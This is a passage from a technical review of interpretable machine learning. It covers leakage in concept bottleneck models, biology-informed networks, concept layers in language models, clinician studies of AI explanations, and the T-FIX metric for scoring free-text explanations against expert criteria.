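where x holds the gene measurements, W the learned weights and φ a simple nonlinear function. The symbol ∘ multiplies the tables entry by entry, so every connection outside a pathway has a weight of 0. Further layers can group pathways into broader processes. The loss is the usual one for the label, and the expert knowledge sits entirely in M.

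The best-known example is P-NET, which Elmarakeby and colleagues presented in *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery* (2021). It used mutations and gene copy numbers from 1,013 tumours to predict whether a prostate cancer had spread and become resistant to treatment, with an AUROC of 0.93. It also correctly classified roughly three quarters of the tumours from other patient collections. The team followed up one highly ranked gene, MDM4, in the laboratory.

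Experts cannot correct a pathway unit's value as they can correct a bone-spur score, because nobody records the pathway's true activity in each tumour. In training, only the genes a unit is allowed to use tie it to the pathway it is named after.

In *Sparsity Is All You Need* (2025), Caranzano and colleagues tested whether real gene sets do anything that arbitrary ones would not. They compared 15 pathway-based models with versions in which they had randomised the pathway information. The randomised versions did about as well overall, and three of them did better than the originals. The randomised versions also picked out genes known to matter in the disease. The benefit seems to come from having few connections, which keeps a network from memorising a small data set, rather than from the biology.

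A unit labelled "DNA repair" may still have something to do with DNA repair, but good accuracy is not evidence that it does. Esser-Skala and Fortelny retrained P-NET for *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (2023) and found that the importance rankings of single units varied from run to run. They also found that the shape of the wiring gave some units higher importance regardless of the disease.

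### Information that leaks through the scores

In a bottleneck model, the true value of a concept may be simply yes or no, while the model's score can be any number, such as 0.73. The extra digits can carry other information to the label predictor, which is called leakage. Margeloiu and colleagues showed this by giving models only one of the ten knee concepts. The true value of the tenth concept alone predicts severity with an error of 0.80, but a joint model with only that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as with all ten (0.42). The score was evidently carrying the model's estimate of severity. Across the ten concepts, the joint models' errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the true values. The errors of sequential and independent models were much closer to those of the true values.

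Concept scores can carry extra information about the label even when the concepts are trained without it, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained a model to recognise two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", on images of handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. The correct answer was always no, so the concepts contained no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, given only the two scores, still correctly classified digits as odd or even 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

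The scores were useful because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not a four". For instance, a detector for fours may give a nine a higher score than a zero, which reveals something about the image's shape. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn that, in medicine, a score for "increased tremors" might predict Parkinson's disease well even if tremors and the disease do not go together in the data.

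Leakage is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. Suppose the label is "yes" when at least two of three independent properties are present, each property is present half the time, and the model's concepts cover only two of them. Half the time, those two are both present or both absent, which determines the label. Otherwise the label depends on the third property, so predictions based only on the first two can be right at most 75% of the time. Mahinpei and colleagues' jointly trained models exceeded 90% on this task because information about the third property had entered the scores for the other two.

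Another reason for doubt is that Margeloiu and colleagues found that the heat map for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, even with independent training. They acknowledge that the heat-map methods may have caused this.

### Hard values, unnamed concepts and their price

One response is to round each score to 0 or 1 before the label predictor receives it, and another, which Margeloiu and colleagues favour, is independent training. Rounding removes much of the extra information but not all of it. Mahinpei and colleagues defined 100 meaningless concepts, each a random division of the space of images, and used them to tell odd digits from even ones. Accuracy was 92% with the exact scores and still 78% with the yes-or-no values. Although each random division gives little information about an image, 100 together locate it fairly well. A long list of expert concepts could likewise predict the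 label for reasons unrelated to their meaning.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a control much like the random gene sets, in which models are trained on shuffled concept labels. A model that relies on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. Models with hard values stayed at or near chance, but a "label-free" model, which doesn't use human concept labels, remained almost as accurate as before. Giving it the true concept values sharply lowered its accuracy, whereas doing so improved the hard models. Hard values do better in this test than in Mahinpei and colleagues', presumably because a network can learn a random division of the images from their pixels, while shuffled labels are unrelated to the pixels.

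*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that hard values reduce accuracy because the two halves of the model cannot adapt to each other. Some developers therefore add unnamed concepts, which are extra units that can carry information the named concepts leave out. When Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on the task with three properties, the extra unit did not reliably learn the missing property, and the named units still carried information about it. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) adds that unnamed concepts make a model harder to interpret and correct.

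Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that some leakage is necessary. Expert lists are rarely complete, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. With only 22 of the bird attributes, an independent model identified 47.6% of the birds, while a model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%. Espinosa Zarlenga's remedy for the loss of control is another term in the training loss,

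L_int = average of L_Y(f(g(x | C := c)), y),

which is the error on the label after someone has replaced every named concept with its true value. Large side-channel models trained without this term barely responded to corrections. With it, they became more accurate as experts' values came in.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five most heavily weighted inputs for each species in the leaky model and the independent one. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as two independent models share (4.45). This is good evidence that the leaky model uses the named concepts in a similar way, but weaker evidence that these concepts decide the prediction, since 500 units with small weights can together outweigh five with large ones. The increase in accuracy from 47.6% to 73.3% suggests that the unnamed units matter a great deal.

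### Named concepts inside language models

No expert list could cover everything a language model needs to choose its next word, so text generation always requires a path around the bottleneck. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) place a layer of named units beside a layer of unnamed ones near the end of Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. A final linear layer combines both to score every possible next token (a word or part of a word).

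Without adversarial training, the final layer might not use the named units. Sun and colleagues therefore train a small linear classifier to recognise the concept from the unnamed units, while training those units to make the classifier fail. To test the result, they set one named unit to 100 and the others to 0, generated text with the model, and used another classifier to check whether the text fitted the chosen concept. They measured the text's quality by perplexity, which is low when a second language model can predict the text well.

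| Data | Named concepts | Steering success | Without adversarial training | Perplexity | Perplexity of ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 116.22 | 84.70 |
| Yelp reviews | 2 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 13.03 | 6.62 |
| News | 4 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 18.25 | 12.52 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 14 | 0.76 | 0.21 | 37.59 | 41.50 |

The adversarial step clearly works. Perplexity nearly doubled on Yelp reviews and rose on two of the other three data sets, though Sun and colleagues call the values similar to the ordinary model's and argue that only values in the hundreds indicate broken text. The named concepts are also very coarse. Two units for "positive" and "negative" can steer a review, but they explain little about why the model chose one word over another.

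To classify text, Sun and colleagues used hundreds of finer concepts, such as "overpriced", which they got from ChatGPT "as a replacement for the domain experts". A separate program scored how well each concept fitted each text. The team then set a concept's score to 0 if ChatGPT had proposed it for a class other than the text's true class. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.1% to 98.1%, about the level of an ordinary model, but by design it leaks the true class into the concept labels. A favourable review that complains about the price scores 0 for "overpriced", because that concept belongs to the negative class. The unit for "overpriced" may therefore learn something closer to "negative review".

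Steerling-8B, a language model from the company Guide Labs, has a far larger catalogue. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe over 33,000 named concepts, which an automated pipeline distilled from millions of documents. The model generates text by filling in masked tokens, several at a time. Before each prediction, it splits its internal state h into three parts,

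h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of directions for named concepts, u is the same for a much larger number of unnamed ones, and ε is the remainder. Because the last layer is linear, the score for each token splits the same way. If the named concepts contribute 1.2 to a token's score, the unnamed ones 2.5 and the remainder 0.3, the total is 4.0 and the named concepts account for 30% of it.

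The equation does not support Guide Labs' claim, in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, that the design "forces every prediction through human-interpretable concepts". It sets no minimum for the share of a prediction that comes from named concepts, and that share can differ for every token and even be negative. Madsen and colleagues report that larger training runs sent more of the prediction through concepts and less through the remainder, but the increase could come from unnamed concepts. The split is exact only because ε is defined as whatever the other two parts leave over, so the sum would be correct even if the concept directions were random.

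The names get their meaning from training. The labels record only that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, so the loss combines the scores kₜ of the chunk's masked tokens into 1 − Π(1 − kₜ), the chance that at least one of them expresses the concept. Two tokens with scores of 0.5 and 0.6 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. But 100 tokens with scores of 0.02 each give 0.87, so the model can satisfy the loss without tying the concept to any particular word. Other loss terms train u to represent what the named concepts miss and penalise correlation between u and k. The developers also randomly drop ε during training, which discourages the model from relying on it.

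Both language models use linear methods to protect against leakage, a linear classifier in one and a penalty on correlation in the other. Mahinpei and colleagues had already found that uncorrelated concept units could still carry information about one another's concepts, because uncorrelated quantities need not be independent. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that learning to predict text can make the named scores encode more than their labels.

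The concept module makes up 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On average, the model scored within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. That comparison does not separate the effect of the module from the effect of less training. For a better test, the team trained a series of smaller models with and without the module. The module reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale.

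*Concept Layers* (2025) adds named concepts to a trained language model, so a user could reduce the influence of "politics" on a credit decision. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) lets the model learn its own concepts at several layers, which avoids a predefined list but leaves no list to compare with an expert's. In all these language models, software or data set labels supplied the concepts. It is still unknown whether a model with a layer built from specialists' own criteria, such as a clinician's signs of sepsis, would write equally fluent text.

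### What enforced agreement can show

Even when a heat map or an internal feature matches an expert group, the model may have based its prediction on something else. An independently trained bottleneck with hard values makes this less likely, because the label predictor receives only the concept values. If a radiologist changes "bone spur" from yes to no and the predicted severity falls from 3 to 2, that drop is the exact effect of the concept value on the prediction.

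Researchers can also use such a model to test whether the experts' list is sufficient. Given their true values, the ten knee concepts predict severity with an error of 0.16, so the reasons radiologists state are nearly enough to determine the grade. A map that highlights the right part of the knee would not show whether those reasons are sufficient.

When training rewards a model for matching experts' concepts, the resulting agreement does not show that the model would have found those concepts by itself. It also does not show how the model recognises a concept. In *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026) built image classifiers that add up a map of scores to make each prediction, so the map that explains the prediction is also used to calculate it. The simplest version classified images accurately, but its maps located the relevant shapes barely better than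 chance.

In a bottleneck, the concept predictor can take the same shortcuts as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' probes. Its score for "enlarged heart" may come from a hospital's tag, and the label predictor would then use a correctly named score based on the wrong evidence.

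## Studies with practising experts

Researchers have tested whether clinicians who see a model's explanations notice when it relies on the wrong evidence. In other studies, experts have rated a model's rules or supplied the standard a model should meet.

### Do explanations help people catch a wrong model?

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles and explains its diagnoses in dermatologists' terms. Fourteen dermatologists explained the diagnoses of 3,611 skin images by choosing from a fixed list of characteristics, such as "grey patterns", and outlining where each one appeared. The model learned to predict these characteristics, and it diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two that indicate melanoma. It also marks the region of the image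 that most influenced its prediction of each characteristic.

The researchers asked 116 clinicians, nearly all of them dermatologists, to diagnose 15 images in three rounds at least two weeks apart. The clinicians worked alone in the first round, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and saw both its diagnosis and its explanation in the third. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on moles, was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with both. The increase from adding explanations was not statistically significant, but the explanations raised the clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the model by 18%.

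More trust is useful only if people trust the model when it is right. When the model was wrong, clinicians agreed with it 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% of the time with them (95% confidence interval for the difference: −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points). The explanations may have had no effect on how often clinicians accepted the model's errors, but nothing suggests that they helped clinicians notice those errors. All the clinicians also saw the explanations last, so part of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the same images for the third time.

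A second study found a small gain in accuracy. Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, used a more accurate model and showed only the explanation in which it was most confident. Seventy-six dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% with the model's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation, a gain of less than half an image per dermatologist. Thirty-four did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same. The explanations again came in the later round, and the researchers acknowledge that memory or differences in diligence could have affected the result.

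They also tracked the dermatologists' eyes and counted fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one point. Without explanations, the dermatologists averaged 14.2 fixations per image when they agreed with the model and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. The dermatologists evidently looked harder when they disagreed, but the explanations hardly changed that difference.

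Unlike the previous two studies, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour and colleagues, 2023) used a model with a systematic fault. It was a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. Participants judged two cases without a model's predictions, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

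ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis* lists the three biases. One version of the model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. Another did the same for heart failure in patients with a body mass index of at least 30, and the last did so for COPD whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. About half the participants saw a heat map with each prediction. Before they saw any predictions, the participants' accuracy was 73.0%. It changed as follows:

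| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The researchers estimated that the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss caused by the biased model, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even the top of that range is less than two thirds of the loss.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the maps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly and stop relying on it. Participants lost accuracy mostly by diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have.

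Such a map helps only if the clinician notices that it covers the wrong place, concludes that the model is at fault, and disregards the prediction. An explanation in words, such as "High risk of pneumonia because the patient is 82", might make this easier because it is simpler to dispute than a patch of colour over the ribs. However, Jabbour and colleagues tested only heat maps, and their study was an online survey. Clinicians may be more careful with real patients.

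Heat maps added little in another specialty too. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The difference between the last two was not significant.

### The argument over single patients

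Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, had already argued against relying on explanations when treating individual patients. Because a heat map does not show what the model detected, doctors will tend to supply a reason that makes sense to them. For example, a dermatologist who finds a suspicious pattern in the highlighted part of a mole may assume the model used it, although the same area may contain ink from a surgical marker. Ghassemi and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model thoroughly, both on its developers' data and on data from elsewhere, instead of requiring explanations.

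Chanda and colleagues agree that testing matters but reply that an explanation can give the missing reason if it names the characteristic as well as its location. A dermatologist who reads "grey patterns" can look for them and reject the explanation if there are none. Even if they are present, though, the model may have responded to something that usually accompanies them, as a probe can.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) records another reply, which compares explanations to the ideal gas law. The law simplifies how gases behave but still helps people understand them, so a simplified account of a model could do the same. But physicists know from experiments when the gas law is accurate and roughly how far off it is elsewhere, while a doctor looking at one patient's heat map has no such information.

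Other writers think the answer depends on the decision. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (2024), a review of the reasons for and against this requirement, describes the view that decisions with more serious consequences need more justification. It also describes the view that a lack of alternatives, such as a shortage of specialists, can excuse a system that offers no explanation.

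The evidence supports Ghassemi and colleagues on the narrower question of catching errors. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. But testing can also miss a spurious cue if that cue still predicts the label in the test data.

### Using disagreement to find faults

Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, found such a cue by asking clinicians about groups of patients instead of individuals. They trained a model on the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to predict death in hospital. The model is a list of 126 weighted rules. Each rule picks out the patients who meet a few conditions, such as being over 75 with low blood pressure and a low coma score. The model adds up the weights of the rules that a patient meets.

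Fifteen clinicians rated how the risk of each group compared with that of all patients, on a five-point scale from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They did not see how many patients in the group had died. The whole task took them 41 minutes on average. The researchers then ranked the groups from lowest to highest risk in two ways and subtracted one rank from the other:

ΔRank = rank by actual death rate − rank by clinicians' average rating.

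If a group ranks 60th by death rate and 100th by the clinicians' rating, its ΔRank is −40, so the clinicians considered it more dangerous than it appeared in the data. The two rankings mostly agreed, and the researchers looked for the causes of the largest differences.

One of these groups contained patients with the lowest scores on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which measures how responsive a patient is. Clinicians rated the group as high-risk because a very low score normally means someone is gravely ill. But patients on a breathing tube also had the lowest score in the database, because staff could not test their responses. Among patients who scored below 8 and had no tube, 28% died, compared with 19% of the patients with a tube. The score therefore mixed two kinds of patient, and the data did not record who had a tube.

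The missing information about tubes also distorted the oxygen ratio, which compares the oxygen in a patient's blood with the oxygen they breathe in. Clinicians rated patients with a high ratio as low risk, but some of these groups had a higher death rate than they expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, nearly all of whom had no breathing tube, and the researchers had filled each gap with the average, 332.6. As a result, most patients with a ratio above 336.67, just over the filled-in value, had a tube, and 13% of those with a tube died. Only 4.6% of those without one died, as the clinicians would have expected. The model had learned to use the ratio as a sign of who had a tube.

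The oxygen ratio was the most important variable for predicting both deaths and the clinicians' ratings. An expert who checked only whether the model relied on the right variable would have found perfect agreement. The clinicians' judgments revealed the fault because they covered what particular values of the variable mean for a patient, which a mask or a list of important features leaves out.

In other cases the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They underestimated the danger of high blood urea and bilirubin, although earlier research had linked both to death. They also overestimated the risk for patients over 80 whose other readings were good. Because either the clinicians or the model can be wrong, Gennatas and colleagues confirmed the problem with the coma scores by writing to the database's maintainers and recovering the tube records from a later release.

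They also tested whether the clinicians' ratings could improve the model. Removing the rules with the most disagreement worsened predictions on other patients from the same data, where the faulty records were as useful as in training, but improved them on a recoded version of the same patients' records and on new patients from the following four years. The model needed about 400 patients to reach its best accuracy on the recoded data when it used only the rules that clinicians largely agreed with, and about 800 when it used the full set. But when only the 53 rules with the closest agreement were left, performance on the recoded and later data fell again.

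As with Ross and colleagues' penalty, a test on data like the training data would not have shown the benefit. Gennatas and colleagues therefore recommend using separate data, ideally from another hospital, to decide how much weight to give experts, although all their own data came from one hospital.

Clinicians' disagreement with the model means less when they also disagree with one another. Gennatas and colleagues propose dividing ΔRank by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings. A ΔRank of −40 becomes −80 if the standard deviation is 0.5 but stays at −40 if it is 1. *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (2025) applies this approach to the decision to take children off a ventilator.

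### Experts who disagree with each other and themselves

In the 2024 melanoma study, two clinicians who looked at the same image often gave different reasons. Chanda and colleagues measured their agreement with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the number of characteristics both people chose, divided by the total number of choices they made. If one clinician chooses two characteristics and another chooses three, with one in common, the coefficient is 2 × 1 / 5 = 0.4. The coefficient averaged 0.28 between pairs of clinicians and 0.27 between a clinician and the model.

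Agreement between the model and clinicians was about as low as agreement among the clinicians themselves, though Chanda and colleagues call it strong alignment. Agreement between model and clinician was higher when both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a mole (0.23).

One expert's habits can also shape a reference. The model's most common explanation for a harmless mole was "melanoma simulator", because one of the 14 dermatologists who labelled the training images had chosen it for most of the moles. Many clinicians in the study did not accept this explanation. For melanomas, clinicians trusted the model more when its explanations overlapped with their own (a correlation of 0.23), but for moles the correlation was slightly negative.

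Some experts also find it hard to state the standard they use. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a language model reproduce the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. The experts, who came from language-technology research and the IT industry, scored qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. Each also described their professional background, wrote down their criteria and explained their scores for a few examples.

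Without any information about the expert, the model matched the expert's score exactly between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. The researchers then used model editing, which makes small, targeted changes to a model's weights. Editing with the expert's background raised average accuracy from about 16% to 29%. Adding the expert's written criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, left it unchanged for one and raised it for one. In the worst case, it fell from 31.7% to 18.3%.

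Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on knowledge they could not put into words, or that their criteria, which they wrote after scoring the proposals, were justifications for the scores. Both explanations are plausible, but the method may also be responsible. The researchers tried only one editing technique on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model from 2024. A stronger model given the criteria as ordinary instructions might follow them better.

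The experts also rescored some proposals about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues do not give the number of scores, and the percentages would fit a sample as small as eight, so the exact figure means little. Still, if experts often differ from their own earlier scores, no model can be expected to match those scores every time. A fair test would compare the model's agreement with an expert to the expert's agreement with themselves.

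Some qualities were much harder to match than others. Accuracy averaged 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness across the editing experiments. Judging innovation requires knowledge of what already exists, which the proposal may not provide. Judging business proposals is also more subjective than identifying organs in a surgical image, so these results apply more to written criteria for open-ended judgements than to anatomical outlines.

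### Signals that experts do not see

Even a reference that all experts accept can omit real information. Gichoya and colleagues (2022), in *AI Recognition of Patient Race in Medical Imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images, which radiologists do not know how to do. On X-rays, the models reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99, and they also worked on images from other hospitals. Obvious explanations did not account for this performance. Body mass index, for example, predicted race with an AUROC of only 0.55. The signal was present in more than one part of the body and at more than one level of detail in the image.

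A model trained to diagnose disease could therefore use race without its developers knowing. If hospitals had underdiagnosed a disease in one group of patients, the model could learn to repeat the underdiagnosis. A heat map highlighting the lungs would look sensible to a radiologist, and the expert reference would contain nothing to compare with the racial signal.

In chess, experts could learn from how a program's play differed from human play. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap Through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for directions that separated the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected. They kept a direction only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games and examples of it could improve a weaker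 version of the program.

Four grandmasters then tried to solve positions based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried to solve new positions. All four did better the second time. With so few players and no comparison group, some of the improvement may have come from practice. But the result suggests at least some of the concepts were useful and people could learn them, although no existing catalogue of chess concepts would have contained them.

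Researchers need evidence beyond the mismatch itself to tell a discovery like these chess concepts from a spurious cue. One test is to hold the suspected cause fixed, as Gennatas and colleagues did when they separated patients with and without breathing tubes. Among patients without a tube, the surprising risk linked to a high oxygen ratio largely disappeared, whereas it should have remained if the high ratio itself raised risk.

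Researchers can also test the model at other hospitals or in later years, where accidental features of the original data are likely to change. This would expose a reliance on one hospital's tag, but not necessarily a reliance on race, because the signal for race carries over between hospitals even if it is poor evidence for a diagnosis.

Stronger evidence comes from acting on the supposed discovery. In chess, players can follow the idea and see whether they win more often. In medicine, a laboratory experiment could test whether a newly found feature is plausibly connected to the disease, and a trial could test whether doctors who know about the feature make better decisions.

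The choice of label also matters. Radiologists assigned the severity grades in the knee X-rays that Koh and colleagues used, so a model that noticed damage the radiologists had missed would count as wrong. Deaths in intensive care and biopsy results for skin lesions depend less on what experts can see in the input, so a model that predicts them can be right where the experts are mistaken. But the model's design can still prevent this. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that by training their model to give dermatologists' reasons, they gave up some of its potential to find patterns that dermatologists do not observe.

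## Turning feature groups into a check on free text

The melanoma model chose its reasons from a fixed list and marked where each one applied, so researchers could count the pixels its marks shared with an expert's mask. A language model that explains an answer in free text can write any sentence, and a sentence has no pixels to count. Researchers therefore need another way to compare its explanation with an expert's annotations.

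### Why sentences are harder to score

A program can find duplicate masks by comparing them pixel by pixel, but sentences can repeat the same evidence in different words. "The patient has a fever" and "her temperature is 102°F" share almost no words, but both are based on one entry in the medical record, so a score that counts sentences will count that entry twice.

*Core* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this weakness in scores of factual accuracy, which split a text into claims and report the share that are true. A biography of Joe Biden that repeated "Biden is a human" ten times would get a perfect score. Language models trained to write obvious or repetitive biographies could score over 80% while conveying almost no knowledge. *Core* instead weights each claim by −log P, where P is the probability of the claim given facts that are true of nearly anyone. A claim with a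 probability of 0.99 has a weight of about 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.05 about 3. The method then selects the set of claims with the largest total weight in which no claim follows from another.

Free text can also mention things that are not in the input, whereas a mask can only select pixels from it, even if they are the wrong ones. For example, a sentence about a patient with suspected sepsis might cite "visible distress" when the record contains only measurements and medications. So someone has to check each sentence against the input before asking whether an expert would accept it as a reason.

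Finally, sentences often support a conclusion only in combination. Fever and a fast heartbeat each have many causes, but clinicians take the two together as a warning sign of sepsis. One mask can contain both readings, whereas an explanation may put them in separate sentences. An expert who judged each sentence alone would find both insufficient. A later sentence can also weaken an earlier one, for instance by adding that the patient had just run up the stairs.

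### From an explanation to a score

T-FIX, which Havaldar and colleagues posted in November 2025 and revised in 2026, replaces the masks with written criteria. It keeps five of the earlier benchmark's tasks (maps of cosmic matter, supernovae, politeness, emotion and gallbladder surgery) and adds two more (predicting sepsis and predicting cardiac arrest). Each task has 100 cases and 6 to 19 criteria, with 78 criteria in total across the seven tasks. A language model answers each case and explains its answer in three to five sentences. An evaluator model, GPT-5-mini in the revised version, then processes the explanation in stages.

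It begins by splitting the explanation into claims, each of which should express one idea and keep the original meaning.

Next, the evaluator drops any claim that the input does not support or that does not help explain the prediction. This removes invented facts, general background and sentences that merely restate the answer. Havaldar and colleagues had to define relevance by these two criteria because vaguer instructions, such as keeping "important" claims, gave inconsistent results. The filter shows that a fact is in the record, but not that the model used it to reach its answer.

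For each criterion, the evaluator then collects the remaining claims that relate to it. An early version of T-FIX scored every claim separately. The experts objected that some criteria depend on several claims at once, so Havaldar and colleagues added the grouping. A claim may belong to several groups or to none.

Last, the evaluator rates each group against its criterion. A group gets 1 if it is specific and fully captures the criterion, 0.5 if it is vague, incomplete or mixed with irrelevant material, and 0 if it is unrelated to the criterion or based on a misinterpretation of it. Havaldar and colleagues first tried a scale with steps of 0.1, but it was unclear what separated a 0.4 from a 0.6, and the ratings changed from run to run.

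Suppose an explanation contains m claims. Let A(k) be the rating of the group for criterion k, and let K[i] be the set of criteria whose groups include claim i. The score of a claim is

ClaimAlign(i) = the largest value of A(k) over all k in K[i],

or 0 if the claim belongs to no group. The score of the explanation is the average over its claims:

T-FIXscore = (1/m) · Σ ClaimAlign(i), summed over i = 1, …, m.

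T-FIX is structured like FIXScore, with claims in place of pixels and groups of claims in place of masks. However, FIXScore tests groups that an explanation method proposes, whereas the T-FIX evaluator forms the groups itself.

### Five claims about one patient

Suppose a model predicts a high risk of sepsis and writes: "The patient has a temperature of 102°F and a heart rate of 118. Her lactate seems a little high. She is 37 and visibly distressed." Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues receive too little oxygen.

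One of T-FIX's nine sepsis criteria requires at least two signs of inflammation throughout the body, such as a temperature above 38°C (100.4°F) and a heart rate above 90 beats per minute. Another requires a lactate level of at least 2 millimoles per litre, and a third requires the patient to be aged 65 or older.

| Claim | Criterion | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Her temperature is 102°F | Two signs of inflammation | 1 |
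| Her heart rate is 118 | Two signs of inflammation | 1 |
| Her lactate seems a little high | Raised lactate | 0.5 |
| She is 37 | None | 0 |
| She is visibly distressed | Dropped, because the record does not mention it | 0 |

The T-FIXscore is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.5. The dropped claim still counts as one of the five. If it did not, the score would be 2.5/4 = 0.625, and a model could add invented facts to an explanation without penalty.

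The score also depends on how the evaluator splits the text. If it treated the temperature and heart rate as one claim, the same explanation would have four claims and a score of 1.5/4 = 0.375. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), from which Havaldar and colleagues adapted their instructions for splitting text, found that the splitting method affects this kind of score. Comparing two models is therefore safer when the same evaluator splits both explanations the same way.

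T-FIX handles invented facts and combined evidence, but its formula does not account for repetition. Suppose the explanation also said that the patient "is running a fever", which would tell an expert nothing new. If the evaluator put this claim in the inflammation group and still rated the group 1, the score would rise to 3.5/6, or about 0.58. If the evaluator treated the repetition as noise and lowered the group's rating to 0.5, all three of its claims would lose half a point and the score would fall to 2/6, or about 0.33.

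Other benchmarks remove repeated material before scoring. *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (2025) uses an automated evaluator to set aside steps that restate an earlier conclusion or contribute nothing to the decision. A similar step could go between T-FIX's filtering and grouping.

### Why a claim takes its highest score

Criteria can overlap, so one claim may receive several ratings. Suppose another explanation mentions a breathing rate of 24 and a systolic blood pressure of 95. Together they fully meet the criterion for qSOFA, a bedside test that requires two of three danger signs. The breathing rate also counts as a sign of inflammation, but that criterion requires two signs and the explanation gives only one. The claim about breathing therefore gets a 1 for qSOFA and a 0.5 for inflammation, and T-FIX uses the 1.

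Havaldar and colleagues justify this choice with a proof. They consider any rule f that combines a claim's ratings into one number between 0 and 1, and propose four conditions for it:

1. If any rating is 1, the result is 1.
2. Adding a rating no higher than the current result never lowers the result.
3. A single rating is returned unchanged.
4. The result never exceeds the highest rating.

The maximum is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions. With the ratings ordered so that the highest, s₁, comes first, f(s₁) = s₁ by condition 3. The other ratings are no higher than s₁, so by condition 2, adding them one at a time keeps the result at or above s₁. By condition 4, the result cannot exceed s₁, so it must equal s₁.

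The average fails this test. A claim rated 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5, which violates condition 1. Adding the 0 rating also lowers the average from 1 to 0.5, which violates condition 2.

The proof has a small gap. It rearranges the ratings, but none of the four conditions makes their order irrelevant. For example, a rule that returns 1 if any rating is 1, and otherwise returns the first rating, satisfies all four conditions. But it gives 0 for the ratings (0, 0.5), where the maximum is 0.5. Adding a fifth condition, that order does not matter, repairs the proof and makes condition 1 unnecessary. This condition is reasonable because the criteria have no natural order.

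Condition 2 is the one an expert might dispute. FIXScore violates it by averaging the scores of a pixel's groups. The difference makes sense to the extent that a method should be scored on the groups it proposes, while a model should not lose points because the evaluator grouped its claims too loosely. Havaldar and colleagues did tell the evaluator to group generously, after it had left out relevant claims.

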